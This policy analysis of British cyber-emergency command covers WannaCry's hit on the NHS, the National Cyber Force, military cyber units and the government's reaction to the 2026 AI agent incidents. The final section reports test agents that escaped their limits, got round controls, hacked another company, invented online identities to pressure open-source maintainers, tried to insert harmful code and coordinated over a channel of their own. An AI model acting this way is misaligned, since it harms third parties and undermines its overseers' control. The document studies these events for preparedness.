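The total is very rough. The largest item, more than three-quarters of it, is also the least certain, because the department had only a few anecdotal reports of what trusts had spent. Even so, repairing the computers probably cost far more than the cancelled care.

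### Who did what

The National Audit Office described these roles:

| Body | Part in the response |
|---|---|
| Department of Health | Acted as lead government department, briefed ministers, and oversaw NHS England and NHS Digital |
| NHS England | Declared the major incident, coordinated the NHS response and put emergency care first |
| NHS Digital | Issued alerts and technical advice, and sent 54 staff to hospitals |
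| NHS Improvement, which oversaw trusts | Telephoned trusts' chief executives |
| NCSC | Supported affected organisations across the UK and issued advice |
| National Crime Agency | Investigated the crime |

The National Crime Agency had to collect basic evidence, such as which devices WannaCry had infected, from every site because no national body held it. Neither the auditors nor Smart mentioned any role for the armed forces, but several large IT suppliers offered to send staff without discussing money.

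### An untested plan

The Department of Health had a plan for responding to a cyber attack, including roles for national and local bodies, but had not tested it at local level. Smart told MPs that this was only because the attack came before the planned tests.

The National Audit Office found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. The department led on cyber security, but NHS England ran the response to major operational incidents. Wormald acknowledged that the NHS could have been "slicker" in the three hours before it declared a major incident. It took almost three more hours to decide that NHS England was in charge.

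Meanwhile, trusts reported the attack to NHS England, NHS Digital or the local police. Smart found that national bodies asked trusts for the same information several times. Many trusts had lost their email or turned it off, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. On 14 May, NHS England and NHS Digital emailed every trust to advise against paying the ransom, but some emails never arrived.

### Unpatched computers

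WannaCry infected NHS systems through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, not because of this confusion. Microsoft had released a patch, a software update that fixed the flaw, on 14 March, and NHS Digital told trusts in both March and April to install it. Every infected NHS organisation had Windows systems that were unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched machines.

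Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, called WannaCry a "zero-day attack" at the MPs' hearing. This was misleading, because the term normally means an attack on a flaw for which no fix exists. But the trusts had a reasonable difficulty with patching. More than half of local NHS organisations told Smart that they had put off patches because taking systems offline might interrupt care.

The failure to patch was also partly a failure of leadership, but it began long before the attack, so deciding more quickly who was in charge on 12 May would not have prevented it. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it could not order them to act. NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, could order improvements, but neither was mainly concerned with IT. The department did not know which trusts had acted on the alerts.

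Unclear leadership did more harm at the 46 trusts that reported disruption but no infection. The auditors attributed some of this disruption to a lack of timely central direction, which left trusts to shut down systems on their own initiative, though doing so may have saved some of them from infection. Better leadership would not have helped other trusts that couldn't reach records held by an infected neighbour.

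An earlier national warning might have prevented some infections, since the number of trusts reporting attacks rose from four to 16 between about 1 pm and 4 pm. But 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, and NHS England believes WannaCry reached those regions early in the day. Any decision made that afternoon would have come too late for many of those trusts.

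### What difference GCHQ made

There is little public evidence that the NCSC's place inside GCHQ changed the response. BT, which ran the NHS's broadband network, gave the specific warning that prompted NHS Digital's April alert, and a private researcher found the kill switch. Shaw told MPs that the NCSC had already taken WannaCry's code apart by then, so its staff might have found the switch an hour or a day later.

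A civil agency could also have done much of what the NCSC did. The NCSC ran the platform on which Hutchins followed the attack, and it worked with NHS Digital over the weekend while antivirus companies updated their products. Wormald said having a single centre for cyber security made things "considerably simpler" for his department. This is good evidence for merging the older cyber bodies, but it doesn't show that the new body had to belong to an intelligence agency.

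GCHQ's secrecy did not visibly delay public advice. The National Cyber Security Centre had posted *Finding the kill switch to stop the spread of ransomware* (2017) on its blog by 13 May. The difficulty was that NHS England and NHS Digital were also giving advice, so the public and the trusts had several official sources to follow.

Intelligence probably mattered more in establishing who was responsible, though the government announced its conclusion seven months after the attack, too late to help hospitals. In December 2017 the Foreign Office blamed North Korean actors known as the Lazarus Group, citing the NCSC's assessment that they were highly likely to be behind WannaCry. The United States blamed North Korea the same week. GCHQ's intelligence may well have contributed, but the government did not publish enough to show how much. Within days of the attack, private researchers had noticed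 similarities between WannaCry and the group's earlier code.

### What changed afterwards

The NHS wrote a Cyber Handbook that put the department in charge during a major incident, with NHS England coordinating the health service's response. A trust that suspected an attack was to first call NHS Digital, which would assess the risk within an hour. National bodies rehearsed a cyber attack in December 2017 and set up text alerts for use when email fails. NHS England has since absorbed both NHS Digital and NHS Improvement, so there are fewer organisations to coordinate.

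The Department of Health and Social Care spent £61 million on local IT security in 2017–18 and agreed a further £150 million over three years. NHS Digital hired IBM to help run a new Cyber Security Operations Centre, and a national agreement with Microsoft gave trusts newer software.

The patching seems to have worked. Shaw told MPs that two later attacks, NotPetya and Bad Rabbit, used the same vulnerabilities and affected no NHS organisation. But all 200 trusts that NHS Digital had assessed by February 2018 failed, mostly against a demanding standard that Smart wanted them to meet by June 2021. Digital Health reported an NHS Improvement committee's estimate that just one of Smart's 22 recommendations would cost about £1 billion to carry out.

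Smart also recommended that NHS Digital should eventually be able to cut off an organisation, a service or a whole part of the country to stop malware spreading. He told MPs that doing this safely would need a lot of preparation, because other hospitals might depend on the one disconnected. The proposal is important for AI-driven attacks, which could spread while officials were still telephoning each trust for its agreement.

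### Stopping the spread and restoring services

Restoring services took days, even though the attack was technically contained within hours in May 2017. Engineers had to rebuild machines at the infected GP practices, and they had to visit many practices because they could not update the computers remotely. They finished 95% of the practices by 17 May and the rest by 19 May. The department assumed in its cost estimate that recovery work continued into June or July.

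A self-spreading attack run by AI agents might be much harder to contain. WannaCry was a fixed program, and every copy of a given version checked the same address. An AI agent could try another method when defenders blocked the first, and its operators would have no reason to give it a kill switch. Even against WannaCry, antivirus companies took until the end of the weekend to update their products. Defenders can now use AI to analyse malicious code faster, but this would do little to speed up visits to hundreds of surgeries.

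Military aid could be more useful for this slower work than for hunting the attacker. Supervised by NHS engineers, service personnel could move equipment and follow a written procedure for reinstalling software. They could not safely start until the technical lead was confident the agent was gone, because it might otherwise reinfect the rebuilt machines.

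## The National Cyber Force and shared military and intelligence command

As far as the public record shows, Britain's response to WannaCry was purely defensive. Britain can also disrupt the computers an attack comes from. The National Cyber Force (NCF) does this work, interfering with systems that adversaries use, while the NCSC helps owners protect their own.

The government created the National Cyber Force (NCF) in 2020 from an earlier offensive cyber programme. Its staff work under one commander and come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's research agency Dstl, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which recruits and runs agents abroad. The fullest official account is the NCF's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), which sets out a plan for roughly half the staff to come from the Ministry of Defence and half from the intelligence agencies.

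The National Cyber Force's headquarters is at Samlesbury in Lancashire, where the King opened the new building on 16 November 2026. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (2026) that the government has committed £5 billion to the force up to 2030. No current staff number is public. The first commander came from GCHQ and the second from the RAF. A third took over in September 2026, according to Martin's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (2026), but officials had still not named that person when the building opened.

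### What the NCF does

The NCF operates every day against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals. It might stop a terrorist group from publishing a video, or cut an adversary's communications at a critical moment. It also works against state hacking groups to support the NCSC.

The National Cyber Force (NCF) often prefers to make a system unreliable over a period rather than shut it down, because adversaries can sometimes replace what they lose and because people who no longer trust their data make worse decisions. The NCF calls this approach the "doctrine of cognitive effect".

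This doctrine could work against a hostile state that had sent AI agents into hospital networks, because the state's operators might lose confidence in the agents. A runaway agent has no operators, so the NCF would have to mislead the agent itself, perhaps with false data. This might be possible, but there is no public evidence that anyone in government has tried it. Ministers would more probably want the agent's servers switched off, and the NCF keeps destructive operations as an option.

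### How ministers authorise an operation

Departments across government help set the requirements for operations, and ministers endorse them. NCF planners then define an objective, study the target's systems, take legal advice and assess the risks. A plan must pass several stages of approval, and staff review the results afterwards. The National Security Council sets overall priorities, and the Foreign Secretary and Defence Secretary are jointly accountable for what the NCF does.

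Every NCF operation must fall within GCHQ's legal functions, even though many of the staff come from the Ministry of Defence. The NCF uses warrants and authorisations under three Acts, of which the Intelligence Services Act 1994 is probably the most important for disruption abroad. Under section 7, a Secretary of State can authorise acts outside the British Islands that would otherwise make the people involved liable under UK law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for one of GCHQ's functions and that their likely consequences are reasonable.

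A section 7 authorisation can cover a whole operation or a type of act, so it need not list each machine, unlike the section 5 warrants that GCHQ would need in Britain. This would help against an AI agent that keeps copying itself. In urgent cases, a senior official can sign an authorisation that the minister has expressly approved, but it lasts only a few days.

The 1994 Act does not require a judge to approve these decisions in advance. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires this, but its rules on hacking mainly concern breaking into equipment to obtain information. An operation to disable a foreign server may therefore get less judicial scrutiny beforehand than an operation to read what is on it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews the use of these powers afterwards.

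### The military's own cyber organisation

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. Electromagnetic warfare means jamming or deceiving the signals that radios, radars and drones depend on. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) explained that the Army, Navy, RAF and Space Command had each run their own units for this work. According to The Record's *UK military to establish new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command*, the Ministry of Defence wanted the new command to lead defensive cyber operations and coordinate offensive ones with the NCF.

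The new body is now called the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force (DCEMF). It belongs to the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, known as Strategic Command until 2025. It had more than 700 military personnel and civil servants by November 2026, according to *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals* (Woollacott, 2026).

The DCEMF sets the NCF's priorities for defence work but does not carry out offensive operations itself. Carolyn Swinney, a serving RAF officer, discussed the reasons for this arrangement in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, an NCF-funded collection edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026). Because the NCF answers to two ministers, its priorities used to come partly from outside the military chain of command. The armed forces can now present their demands together, but they still have to compete with the intelligence agencies and other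 departments for the NCF's time.

The DCEMF also sends "hunt forces" to countries in Europe and Asia to look for hackers preparing to attack British military systems. They go only with the host country's agreement. Their commander, Major General Mike Fayers, said AI had cut the time available to deal with a software flaw from a few days to "double-digit minutes".

None of this gives the DCEMF a standing role in civilian networks. A hospital that wanted help from DCEMF specialists would have to request military aid, normally through the NCSC.

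However, the headquarters that coordinates such aid, Standing Joint Command, became Homeland Joint Command on 2 December 2026. It commands more than 19,000 people, including some with cyber skills, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new military command centre to boost homeland defence* (2026). Its tasks include commanding the forces' contribution to joint government responses to cyber attacks. Standing Joint Command's published list of support did not include such responses.

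This makes it clearer who would command troops in a cyber emergency, but not how much they could do. The 19,000 include the Ministry of Defence's police and the guards at its bases, and the ministry did not give a number for cyber specialists. It also did not say whether DCEMF teams would come under Homeland Joint Command if they were sent to help a hospital.

### Where defence ends and disruption begins

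The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into or impair a computer without authority. Someone defending a victim's network has the owner's permission, so the work is lawful whether they are an NCSC official, a private contractor or a soldier.

Military aid adds a minister's approval, a charge for the help and a military chain of command, but it gives the specialists no extra legal power over computers. A military team at a hospital in Newcastle could remove an AI agent from the hospital's own servers. It could not follow the agent's connection to a server abroad and delete another copy there without an authorisation of the kind the NCF uses, because that would be disruption.

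In practice, defence and disruption can be very similar. Blocking the agent's traffic at the hospital's firewall is defence, but sending a command back along the same connection to crash the agent's server is disruption, even if the same person does it a minute later. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry around the world using only defence, because all he did was register a web address that nobody owned.

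Private firms face the same restriction. In their chapter for MacColl and colleagues, Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry suggested that a minister could issue a warrant for a company to do work that would otherwise break the Computer Misuse Act. They found some signs that this already happens for surveillance but no public evidence that it happens for destructive operations.

### An illustration: rented servers in a friendly country

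In this invented case, an AI agent is delaying test results in English hospitals and payments at several banks. Investigators trace it to 40 servers that an unknown customer has rented from a hosting company in a NATO country. Nobody knows yet whether a hostile state sent the agent or a developer lost control of it.

The quickest remedy is to ask the hosting company to stop the agent. Any victim can do this, though the company would be more likely to act on a request from the NCSC or the National Crime Agency. The company controls the servers and can probably suspend the customer under its contract, without a court order or a minister's signature. It should first save the logs and a copy of the agent, which investigators will need. It might still hesitate if the evidence is weak or other customers share the servers.

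British officials can approach the host state at the same time. The NCSC would call its counterpart there, and the National Crime Agency would contact the local police, who can use their own legal powers to seize the servers. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, keep 24-hour contact points for such requests. If these approaches were too slow, the Foreign Secretary could call a minister in the other government.

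If all of this failed, the NCF could try to disable the servers without permission. The Foreign Secretary would probably sign the authorisation after consulting the Defence Secretary, but the NCF has not published which minister signs which authorisations. The legal basis would also need care, because if the agent had escaped from a British company by accident, national security might be the only one of GCHQ's permitted purposes that still applied.

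British authorisation would protect the NCF's staff only from British law. The host country's laws against hacking would still apply. Since 2018 British governments have argued that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, but France, Germany and the Netherlands think it does. An ally might therefore regard the operation as unlawful even if it agreed that the agent had to be stopped.

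Disrupting the servers without permission would also be a worse way to stop the agent than having the hosting company disconnect all 40 at once. The NCF would have to find a way into them, might miss one, and could destroy evidence that the local police needed. Acting without permission would make sense mainly if lives were at risk and neither the company nor the host state would act in time.

A better option is a joint operation with the host state's consent. The DCEMF's hunt forces show that friendly governments will accept British cyber teams on their territory, though to protect military systems. Britain and its allies would need to agree the terms beforehand, because the agent could move to another country while diplomats were still discussing the first. No such agreement for AI agents is public.

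The response would involve several chains of authority:

| Task | Who does it | Minister responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hospitals running | NHS England | Health Secretary |
| Coordinate the response to failing payments | Treasury | Chancellor |
| Advise victims and contact the host state's cyber agency | NCSC | Foreign Secretary |
| Ask foreign police to seize the servers | National Crime Agency | Home Secretary |
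| Send military specialists to a hospital | Homeland Joint Command | Defence Secretary |
| Disable the servers without permission | NCF | Foreign and Defence Secretaries jointly |

The Foreign Secretary has the most overlapping responsibilities, being responsible for the NCSC's advice, diplomacy with the host state and, jointly, the NCF. This overlap is useful because the Foreign Secretary can hold back an operation against an ally's servers while British diplomats are asking that ally for help. But GCHQ would advise the same minister on whether disruption was necessary while supplying many of the people who would carry it out.

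COBR could decide which approach to try first and who should speak to the hosting company. Otherwise, the company might get conflicting requests from the NCSC, the police and the victims. A COBR decision is not a legal authorisation, though, so a Secretary of State, or an official acting on the minister's express instructions, would still have to sign one.

### Whether shared command saves time

The case for shared command is that GCHQ knows the adversary's networks, the military knows how to plan operations, and neither has to negotiate for the other's help once an emergency begins. The National Cyber Force says its approval processes can keep up with fast operations. It also builds tools that it can adapt to different targets.

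Chatham House made a similar argument for the new military command before it existed. It expected a single structure to help the forces detect threats and respond faster, but warned that agencies and services with different cultures would be hard to coordinate.

Another contributor to the collection, the researcher Neil Ashdown, attributed the advantage to Britain's small size, saying that officials who know and trust each other can make compromises that would cause a public fight in Washington. He called the NCF the ultimate "fudge", meaning an arrangement everyone can accept but nobody would have chosen first. Such trust is useful in a crisis, but it depends on who holds the jobs and may not extend to a health official or an AI company that has never dealt with the NCF.

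Shared command probably saves some time, though there are no published figures for how long any NCF operation took to approve. It can't remove the slowest part of the work, which is learning enough about a system to interfere with it safely. The NCF says this is why operations often take a long time to plan. Staff may have studied a hostile state's servers for years, but they would know nothing about machines that an AI agent had rented that morning.

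The NCF might also be busy. In the collection's conclusion, Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, asked what the NCF's fundamental role was, given its limited resources and many customers. He doubted that it could be the government's only organisation for offensive cyber operations. If a hostile state attacked hospitals during a military crisis, the armed forces and the health department could both want the same specialists.

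### When a civil incident looks like a conflict

Critics can object that bringing in a partly military force makes a civil incident look like a conflict. The danger is greatest when nobody knows who is responsible. In October 2026, hackers overheated supermarket freezers in France and spoiled food worth millions of euros. Russian hackers released a video claiming responsibility, but the French government later blamed Iran, according to Forces News' *Hunting hackers*. A government that had acted on the video would have retaliated against the wrong country. A runaway AI agent may have no attacker behind it, and military language could encourage ministers to look for one.

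Secrecy makes this worse. The NCF does not generally admit to its operations, and sometimes does not want its targets to realise that anyone has interfered with them. This may be sensible against terrorists, but if the NCF acted on an ally's servers, the host government could find an intrusion it couldn't explain and mistake the NCF's work for part of the attack.

The NCF responds that it assesses the risk of escalation before it acts, and would rarely if ever get involved where traditional responses would be effective. It also works against criminals and people who share images of child abuse, so its involvement doesn't by itself imply a conflict between states. This is a fair reply for planned operations, but it is less reassuring for an emergency in which officials have minutes to decide whether traditional responses have failed.

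The forces' culture could also matter. Swinney wants the DCEMF to develop a "warfighting culture" that accepts limited risks to achieve its mission. That is reasonable for a military command, but a hospital needs people who will leave an infected machine running if a patient depends on it. The military aid rules help because they leave the hospital in control of its network, but they would not apply to an NCF operation abroad.

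### Who answers to Parliament

Two ministers are jointly accountable for the NCF. When its headquarters opened, the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, praised it as an investment in defence innovation, while the Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, praised the intelligence agencies. After a failed operation, each minister could leave the explanation to the other, and an MP might not know whom to question. The lead department's minister would also have to answer for the emergency, perhaps without knowing what the NCF had done.

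Officials reply that ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny make Britain's system "one of the strongest in the world". The committee, commissioner and tribunal that oversee GCHQ also oversee the NCF. These are substantial checks on whether an operation was lawful, but they are less effective at showing the rest of Parliament which minister made a decision, because much of the scrutiny happens in private. The 2023 paper also gave little detail on how the NCF applies its ethical standards, as Martin noted.

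The Prime Minister could fix part of this without revealing secrets by naming in advance the minister who would answer to Parliament for disruption during a civil emergency. The Foreign Secretary is the obvious choice, since GCHQ's legal functions limit every NCF operation and another government would be the most likely to complain.

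## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the government's response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) did things that their operators had neither asked for nor expected. No hostile state or criminal was directing them. These incidents are the closest real cases so far to a runaway agent, although all of them began in tests or development work.

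Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's main account of the incidents on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*. In these cases, people gave an agent a task, usually with some information about its surroundings or rules to follow, and left it to work for hours or days. Some agents got round technical controls and accessed external systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. Some tried to persuade real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents set up their own communication channel and used it to coordinate for several days.

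In one case in July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair to Narayan.

Narayan gave MPs several reasons not to panic. In some tests, the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Others had faulty settings or tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. Some operators had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. Narayan thought existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of the incidents.

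He also said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Both statements can be true only if those standards are well below best practice. A hospital or bank that meets every legal requirement may therefore still be exposed to an agent that somebody else failed to contain.

### AISI's own incident

AISI tests what new models could do for an attacker, so it gives the models some of the freedom an attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this includes access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off.

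During one such test, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents repeatedly tried to act against real people and organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted AISI's technical paper, which recorded 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, so at most about one attempt in six involved such action. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

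The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to the legal news service Out-Law, an agent tried to add harmful code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the people running it.

AISI stopped the tests, investigated, and disclosed the incident on 4 August. A reader's comment on Schneier's security blog post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists the bodies that AISI called in: the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, the NCSC, the code-hosting site GitHub, the models' developers and AISI's American counterpart. The list doesn't include the armed forces. It is second-hand evidence but plausible, because each body on it knew or controlled something that AISI didn't.

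AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. With the NCSC's support, staff had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time, and reconsidered how they designed them. The new monitoring suggests that staff were not watching every test in real time in July. That would be a serious weakness in an emergency, because AISI's agents were active over four days and WannaCry did most of its damage to the NHS in a single day.

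### A chronic risk with no coordinator

Government planners had considered loss of control before the summer. In a February 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said the 2025 National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic risk", which the government assesses separately as a medium- and long-term challenge. Loss-of-control scenarios were in an AI risk register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

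Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual problems, such as job losses or growing dependence on a few companies, but not for an agent that does its damage over a weekend. If AI had been classed as an acute risk, a lead department would have had to prepare a plan. In his March answer on loss of control, Narayan named research but no body coordinating such preparations.

DSIT had already put the scenarios in its register, so officials knew about the risk and could have planned for it before July. Ministers could say in their defence that they had little evidence to plan with, but this is only partly convincing. Officials had no real incident to point to, and it is much easier to get a busy department to rehearse something that has already happened.

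### AISI moves to the Cabinet Office

AISI was moving from DSIT to the Cabinet Office when its agents misbehaved. On 22 July, three days before the incident began, the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), on how Andy Burnham was dividing up DSIT. AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI also moved to the Cabinet Office, while telecommunications and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and science and innovation went to the new business department.

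Cyber security policy also moved to DCMS. Grace Carter, who works on government affairs at the software company Elastic, complained to SC Magazine UK that cyber security was in neither the department's name nor its main remit.

Being part of the Cabinet Office now gives AISI clear advantages in an emergency. The Cabinet Office runs COBR's secretariat and steps in when no department is the obvious lead, so it would have to choose which department leads the response to a runaway agent. AISI's scientists could warn the right people there without going through another ministry.

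The move has two disadvantages. The Cabinet Office is now in charge of spreading AI through the civil service, and a warning from AISI about a popular model could be awkward for that programme. The Cabinet Office might also have to coordinate the response to an emergency caused by its own institute, at least until it found a lead department. This could have happened in July if the harmful code had got into the open-source project and hospitals and banks had then installed it.

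Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* (2026), a comment for the think tank Institute for Government. She argued that DSIT could look at AI together with other technologies, whereas three departments now had to work out their roles while reorganising. She pointed out that Narayan had duties in two departments, neither of which included the Government Digital Service, which builds much of the state's technology. She advised Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities.

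This advice is good for emergencies too, but her argument for DSIT is weaker there. Dunlop acknowledged that DSIT had at first struggled to influence the rest of government. A young department with that problem would have found it hard to tell the Treasury or the health department what to do in a crisis. Narayan now attends Cabinet, which DSIT's junior ministers did not, and the centre can call ministers together at any hour. The more immediate problem is the disruption of moving staff, budgets and computer systems while officials are writing a new emergency plan.

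### The AI Taskforce and the AI Cabinet Committee

The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new central office that houses Number 10 and the Cabinet Office's core functions. The taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI, is in charge of overall strategy, with an emphasis on growth and public services. The similarly named Taskforce RAID is a separate military project that reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff and supplies AI to the forces.

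On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. The committee will deal with both the opportunities of AI and its safe management, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. At his request, AISI published its letter briefing him on the growing risks. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

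| Body | Where it sits | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cabinet Office | Test advanced models and research their risks |
| AI Taskforce | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Drive overall AI strategy |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Cabinet, with the Prime Minister in the chair | Take ministers' decisions on AI |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Advise on securing agents and lead technically on cyber incidents |

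The Cabinet committee may be the most useful addition, because a Prime Minister who chairs it can settle arguments between departments. It could name a lead department for a runaway agent before one appears, and tell that department to draw up and rehearse a plan, but Burnham didn't say whether it would.

The AI committee is less likely to run the response itself. COBR has the staff, rooms and procedures for that, and a second committee of ministers could easily repeat the confusion of the pandemic's first months. The simplest arrangement would be for the AI committee to make the plans and COBR to use them.

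### £115 million for biosecurity and agent incidents

Before the July incidents, the government had already decided to pay for an emergency team. On 30 June, Jarvis announced £115 million to improve defences against AI threats in *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to MPs as Defence Secretary. The trade association ADS reported in *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation* that the money would go towards biosecurity and addressing the risks from autonomous agents.

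In September, Narayan said the £115 million would fund two programmes. One would be on AI biosecurity, which covers the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The other would build an "agentic AI incident response capability" for the UK government. He didn't say how much each would get.

Neither Jarvis nor Narayan said which department would run the new capability or who would command it. The £115 million is in a defence plan, but that doesn't show that the Ministry of Defence will run the capability. The AI chapter of the ministry's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) lists four investments worth £300 million over four years, all for military use, and the £115 million isn't among them. Jarvis also presented that money separately from the forces' own AI funding. Narayan's phrase "UK Government" suggests something wider than a military unit, but it could also describe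 a team that the ministry hosts for the rest of government.

In October, officials were still deciding how the state should respond to an agent incident. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, said that the NCSC and AISI were working on the response. It acknowledged that a major incident could move faster and spread wider than those governments had prepared for, and that responding would need new expertise. This order of work is sensible if the capability is still months away, but worrying if ministers expect to need the team soon.

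The choice of owner matters, because each of the likely candidates would bring different habits and rules:

- The Ministry of Defence is used to keeping people on standby and sending them out at short notice. But civil authorities would presumably have to ask for its team through the military aid process, with ministers' approval and perhaps a bill, unless the government agreed a standing arrangement.
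- The NCSC already handles incidents every day, and victims know how to reach it. It would have to hire or borrow people who understand how AI models behave.
- AISI has that expertise. Narayan put its technical staff at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave on 12 October. But it is a research body, and few researchers take a job expecting to be on call at three in the morning.

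A joint team of NCSC and AISI staff under one civilian head looks like the best option, since neither body has all the skills needed. The National Cyber Force shows that people from different organisations can work under one commander. The head could be based in the Cabinet Office, near COBR, with military specialists available on request. But the Cabinet Office coordinates other people's operations and seldom runs its own, so it might be better for the team to use the NCSC's control room and duty rota.

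Whoever commands the team will have authority only over its own staff. The funding gives the team no right to enter or switch off other people's computers. Like the NCSC, it would need the owner's permission or a warrant to do that, and in most cases it would depend on the cooperation of the agent's developer.

The Ministry of Defence has promised Parliament an annual update on the Defence Investment Plan, with the first due by July 2027. If the £115 million stays in the ministry's accounts, that update should show who is spending it.

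### More money for defending networks

Most of the government's other measures aim to make computer systems harder to break into. In August the NCSC published advice on how to use AI agents securely. It is also leading the development of Cyber Shield, a long-term project with industry that uses AI to strengthen the country's cyber defences. In September Narayan listed £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. The November Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

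According to the Cabinet Office, two pilots that used advanced AI on the government's own systems helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. The government is extending the pilots, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. The Prime Minister's Office linked the urgency to the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably helped.

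Better defences would protect a hospital from both criminals and escaped AI agents. They would do less to stop a developer from losing control of an agent, and they would not establish who makes decisions once that happens.

### Near misses and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government is legislating mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours instead of 72, and would face larger fines for neglect.

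In September Narayan spoke of addressing AI by clarifying the NCSC's guidance, its assessment framework for essential services, or a forthcoming code of practice, none of which would necessarily require a change to the Bill. In October the Cabinet Office went further and promised to explore strengthening parts of the Bill against AI risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

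The Bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass it. The Office described only one new amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services, and did not mention near misses. The October ideas were not yet firm proposals, though they may still appear as amendments or in regulations made after the Bill passes.

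On its present outline, the Bill might not have required AISI, or a British company in the same position, to report the July incidents. AISI is part of government, which the Bill doesn't cover. A company that tests a model is not obviously running an essential service, a data centre or someone else's IT. If it rents space in a data centre, the data centre's owner would have to report serious attacks, but might not know what its customer's agents were doing. To cover those with the most to report, a duty to report near misses would have to apply directly to AI developers.

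Ministers would also have to decide which incidents developers must report. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in one set of tests, and a developer that runs thousands of tests a week could find far more. If every odd result were reportable, the NCSC would receive more reports than it could handle, while a rule limited to serious cases would leave the developer to judge what was serious. A workable rule might be to require a report whenever an agent tries to act on systems outside the test, whether or not it succeeds.

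Companies have good reasons to dislike such a rule. A report could reveal commercial secrets, scare customers or help someone sue. The NCSC has found that fear of fines makes companies more guarded after an attack, and the same would probably happen here if a regulator could punish a developer for information it had volunteered. Developers might also run fewer risky tests or move them to another country, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

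Near-miss reporting is probably the most useful of the AI changes under discussion. Britain has thousands of ordinary cyber attacks to learn from but hardly any cases of escaped agents, so each case matters more. AISI's own report shows that an organisation can publish a frank account within days and survive it. The law could make others more willing to do so by barring regulators from basing a fine on a prompt, honest report.

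The 24-hour limit would help less, because it starts only when somebody notices the incident. An unmonitored agent could run for days before anyone has a duty to report it.

### Proposals for emergency powers

A report has no force to stop anything. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, wants the government to be able to give AI companies orders in an emergency. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Preparing for AI emergencies*, summarised its proposals for a UK AI bill. Ministers would have three main powers:

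- to obtain information from AI companies
- to direct what the companies do
- if necessary, to restrict access to their models.

The Centre also wants the government to learn more about threats from advanced AI before a crisis, and to test the country's readiness regularly with the leading companies. According to TIME, which saw the report before publication, the report's central claim is that the government lacks the powers to respond to disasters such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

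Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act could probably require a company in the UK to hand over records or suspend a service. But lawyers would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, while the agent was still running. A dedicated power would let Parliament decide the limits in advance and let companies prepare for an order.

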